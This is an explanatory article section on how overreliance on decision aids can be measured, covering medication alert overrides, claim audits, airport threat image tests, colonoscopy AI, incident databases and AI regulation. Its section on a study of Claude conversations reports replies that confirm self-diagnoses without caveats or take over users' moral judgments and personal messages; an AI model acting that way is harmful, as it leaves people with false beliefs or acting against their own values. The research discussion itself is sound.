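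Two or three weeks is long enough to find out whether people accepted the job, but they may not know for a year whether they are glad they did. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for the short follow-up, and a longer one would probably lose more of them. It would also need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of the writing group and 55% of the chatbot's users were satisfied after a year. Researchers would still not know which of the people who moved would have been happier staying.

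## Measuring reliance in everyday use

When people use a decision aid for real work, nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong, whereas researchers usually do in an experiment. Organisations often know how frequently people override the aid, but they can learn little about overreliance from that figure alone.

The rate at which a person overrides a decision aid is not enough to tell whether they catch its errors. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company reviews 1,000 software recommendations about whether to pay a claim. Twenty of them are wrong, and she overrides 20, a rate of 2%. If she overrode the 20 wrong ones, all her decisions are right. If she overrode 20 correct ones, she also accepted all the wrong ones, and 40 of her decisions are wrong.

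### Overridden medication alerts

Much of the research on overrides concerns software that warns doctors about prescriptions, for example when two medicines interact. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, reviewers also judged a sample of the overrides and found between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

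The override rate is a poor guide to how many overrides are justified. According to *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of alerts related to patients' kidney function, and reviewers approved 29% of the overrides they examined. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that prescribers overrode 60% of alerts about drug interactions, and reviewers approved 68% of the overrides in their sample. That sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the 68% may not apply to other prescribers.

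An unjustified override is a form of underreliance. To find overreliance, reviewers must also look for doctors who changed a sound prescription because of a bad warning. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports such a review of 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department.

| | Physician responded appropriately | Physician responded inappropriately | Reviewers couldn't tell |
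|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | 13 followed | 15 overridden | 0 |
| Inappropriate alert | 340 overridden | 8 followed | 6 |

Physicians overrode more than half of the appropriate alerts but wrongly followed only about 2% of the inappropriate ones. Underreliance was therefore more common than overreliance, although both counts are small and reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was appropriate (their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.28). The researchers chose 20 kinds of alert that physicians often overrode, so the results don't describe the whole hospital.

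The study also shows that a software log can make physicians appear to rely on alerts far more than they do. The log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, because the physician changed the order after seeing the alert. But patients' records showed that at least 155 of these were overrides, since the physician issued the same prescription again within 48 hours.

Overrides in the log were also ambiguous because the alerts appeared as text beside the order and required no response. A physician who left a prescription unchanged might have considered the warning and rejected it, or might never have noticed it.

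### Auditing what people accept

The insurer can estimate overreliance by checking a sample of the recommendations its claims handler accepted. An experienced colleague re-examines all 20 claims on which she overrode the software and finds that the software was wrong about 15 of them. He also re-examines 100 of the 980 claims on which she accepted its recommendation, chosen at random, and finds one error. That suggests about 9.8 errors among all 980, so

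share of wrong advice accepted = 9.8 / (9.8 + 15) ≈ 40%

This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single error. The true number of accepted errors could plausibly be from one to about 52, so the share could be between 6% and 78%. If the colleague instead checked 500 accepted claims and found five errors, the range would narrow to between 25% and about 56%.

When errors are rare, an audit is more efficient if it concentrates on claims where errors are more likely or more costly. The insurer might audit half of the largest claims and a twentieth of the rest. Each error found among the largest claims then counts as two, and each error found among the rest counts as 20. Without these weights, the results would not represent the handler's work as a whole.

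The auditor should reach his own decision before seeing the software's recommendation or the handler's decision. Otherwise he may defer to the software as well, and the audit will miss the errors that are easiest to overlook.

An audit like this applies the outcome standard, so it doesn't show whether the handler would have made the same mistakes alone. The insurer could ask other handlers to decide the same claims without the software. If they made the same mistakes 40% of the time, the software would account for only about six of her ten accepted errors.

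### Inserting test items into live work

An organisation can plant errors instead of waiting for them to occur. Many airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image.

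*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The machines did not detect explosives automatically, so the tests measured how well screeners found threats, not how much they relied on an aid. To measure overreliance in the same way, an organisation would have to plant wrong advice, as Hunter and colleagues propose with their reliance drills. But the airport data show how many tests such a programme needs and what can go wrong with them.

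The airport needed many tests per screener to compare individuals reliably. In the earlier years, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 required between 159 and 324 tests per screener, depending on the period.

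Few workplaces could plant that many errors. If the insurer planted one in every 100 claims and a handler dealt with 30 claims a day, she would need about a year and a half to see 100 planted errors. The number needed would differ from the airport's, but reporting results for a whole team would probably be more practical than for each handler.

Test items also have to look real, because people who learn to recognise fakes may do well on the tests and still miss real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with inserted threats. The screeners judged that about 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

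Even so, scores on the inserted images predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the inserted ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would miss.

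The airport also had no usable record of false alarms, which it would have needed to calculate screeners' sensitivity.

Planted wrong advice carries a risk that the threat images inserted at airports don't, because someone may act on it. The software would have to reveal each planted error before it led the insurer to wrongly refuse a claim. Revealing errors also reminds people to check, which is one reason airports insert the images. The results therefore describe people who know they are being tested.

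### Taking the aid away

Another approach is to measure how people perform without the aid after they have used it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the best-known example, an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. Doctors there had begun using AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

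Sánchez treats this as a warning sign rather than proof that AI eroded the doctors' skill, because other things may have changed between the two periods. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

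| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences such as patients' age, the researchers found no significant difference between either group's results before and after AI. However, the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial is therefore evidence against a large loss of skill, but a moderate one remains possible.

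Testing people without the aid measures lost skill, which is different from overreliance. One doctor may become worse at finding growths without the AI but still carefully inspect the areas it leaves unmarked, while another may keep her skill but stop checking those areas.

A withdrawal test is still useful for studying overreliance because it updates the unaided baseline. Suppose doctors like those in Poland find adenomas in 30% of colonoscopies when they use AI. That is 1.6 percentage points above their rate of 28.4% before AI was introduced, and 7.6 points above their current unaided rate of 22.4%. The larger figure is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to switch the AI off now, but part of that benefit may only make up for skill that doctors lost by using it.

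### Reading conversations at scale

Chatbot developers have records of millions of conversations, but they seldom know which replies were wrong or what users did next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their values.

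A Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The table gives four of these scales, with the rates Anthropic published in its summary.

| Label | What the model looked for | Conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Replies that could lead to false beliefs, such as confirming a self-diagnosis without caveats | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
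| Action distortion potential | The user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user appears to need AI to get through the day | 1 in 2,500 |

None of these labels measures overreliance directly. The first depends largely on what Claude wrote. If Claude confirms someone's guess that she has a rare disease, the conversation can be rated severe whether she believes the reply or goes straight to a doctor. The second and third come closer to measuring inappropriate delegation, but asking for a draft message doesn't show that the person sent it or that it misrepresented her. The fourth covers a person's general dependence on AI, whether or not she followed any bad advice.

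Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because they saw only single conversations and could seldom observe people's values or later actions. If someone checks a reply with a pharmacist or on another website, the chat contains no trace of it, so researchers cannot distinguish that person from someone who checked nothing.

Some people returned to the conversation and described what had happened. Users who had sent messages that Claude drafted sometimes wrote that they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These reports are better evidence of harm, but they leave out everyone who acted on a reply and never mentioned it.

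Users' ratings of these conversations are also a poor guide. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They did so less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably, perhaps because they hadn't discovered that the beliefs were false.

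Very low rates are sensitive to labelling mistakes. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 1,150 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would produce about 750 false labels. Anthropic compared the model's labels with human ones, but a classifier can agree well with people on a test sample and still have an error rate that matters for behaviour this rare.

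Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this result comes only from conversations that users chose to rate. Anthropic can't tell whether people's behaviour changed or different people began to leave ratings.

The study excluded purely technical conversations, so it provides no evidence about programmers who accept faulty code. Coding agents, which can edit files and run commands, often ask for permission before they act, and these requests provide another kind of record. The approval rate has the same weakness as the claims handler's override rate, since a programmer who approves 980 of 1,000 requests may have read all of them or none.

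A programmer may also have good reason to approve an agent's requests without reading them if she tests and reviews the finished code before anyone uses it. A log that ends when the agent finishes would miss those checks. Developers could learn more by linking approvals to later events, such as failed tests or changes she reversed, and by having independent reviewers audit a random sample of the code she kept. They could also ask some users to share records of the websites and tests they used to check the agent's or chatbot's work.

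### Counting reported incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models read the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models agreed. They found 147, or 11%.

To test these labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. According to the reported results, the models had flagged 37 of the 100, and the researcher agreed with 26 of those. The researcher also found 11 cases of overreliance among the 63 incidents the models had not flagged. If the same proportions held across the whole database, about 103 of the 147 flagged incidents would be genuine and the models would have missed about 210 others, making the true total more than twice the published count.

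That calculation is uncertain because it relies on one person's judgement. The paper also describes the test sample as half flagged and half unflagged, which doesn't match the 37 in its results. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend more validation before anyone uses the labels for precise comparisons.

Even if every incident were labeled correctly, the labels would not be enough to work out how often people overrely on AI, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without an incident. If twice as many people use AI and the same share of them overrely on it, the number of overreliance incidents will probably double. Dividing by all reported incidents doesn't solve this, because if reports of deepfake scams increase, the share of incidents that involve overreliance will fall even if people overrely on AI as often as before.

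An incident also enters the database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI and reports it. A lawyer who cites six invented court cases is likely to be caught, but a patient who follows slightly wrong advice about a medicine may never learn that it was wrong. The database is more useful for finding kinds of failure to study than for estimating how common they are.

### What regulators ask for

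Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. But Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong output.

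Knowing about these errors offers little protection on its own, since crews that Skitka taught about them still followed many wrong directives.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on which decision-support software it regulates as a medical device. By law, one condition for exemption is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In the 2022 version, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or when a clinician must act quickly. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

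To qualify for the exemption, software must allow clinicians to review its recommendations. A developer can meet this condition by explaining the software's reasoning clearly, even if most clinicians never read the explanation. A hospital would have to audit clinicians' decisions or plant errors to find out how many wrong recommendations they accept, and neither Article 14 nor the exemption requires it to do so.
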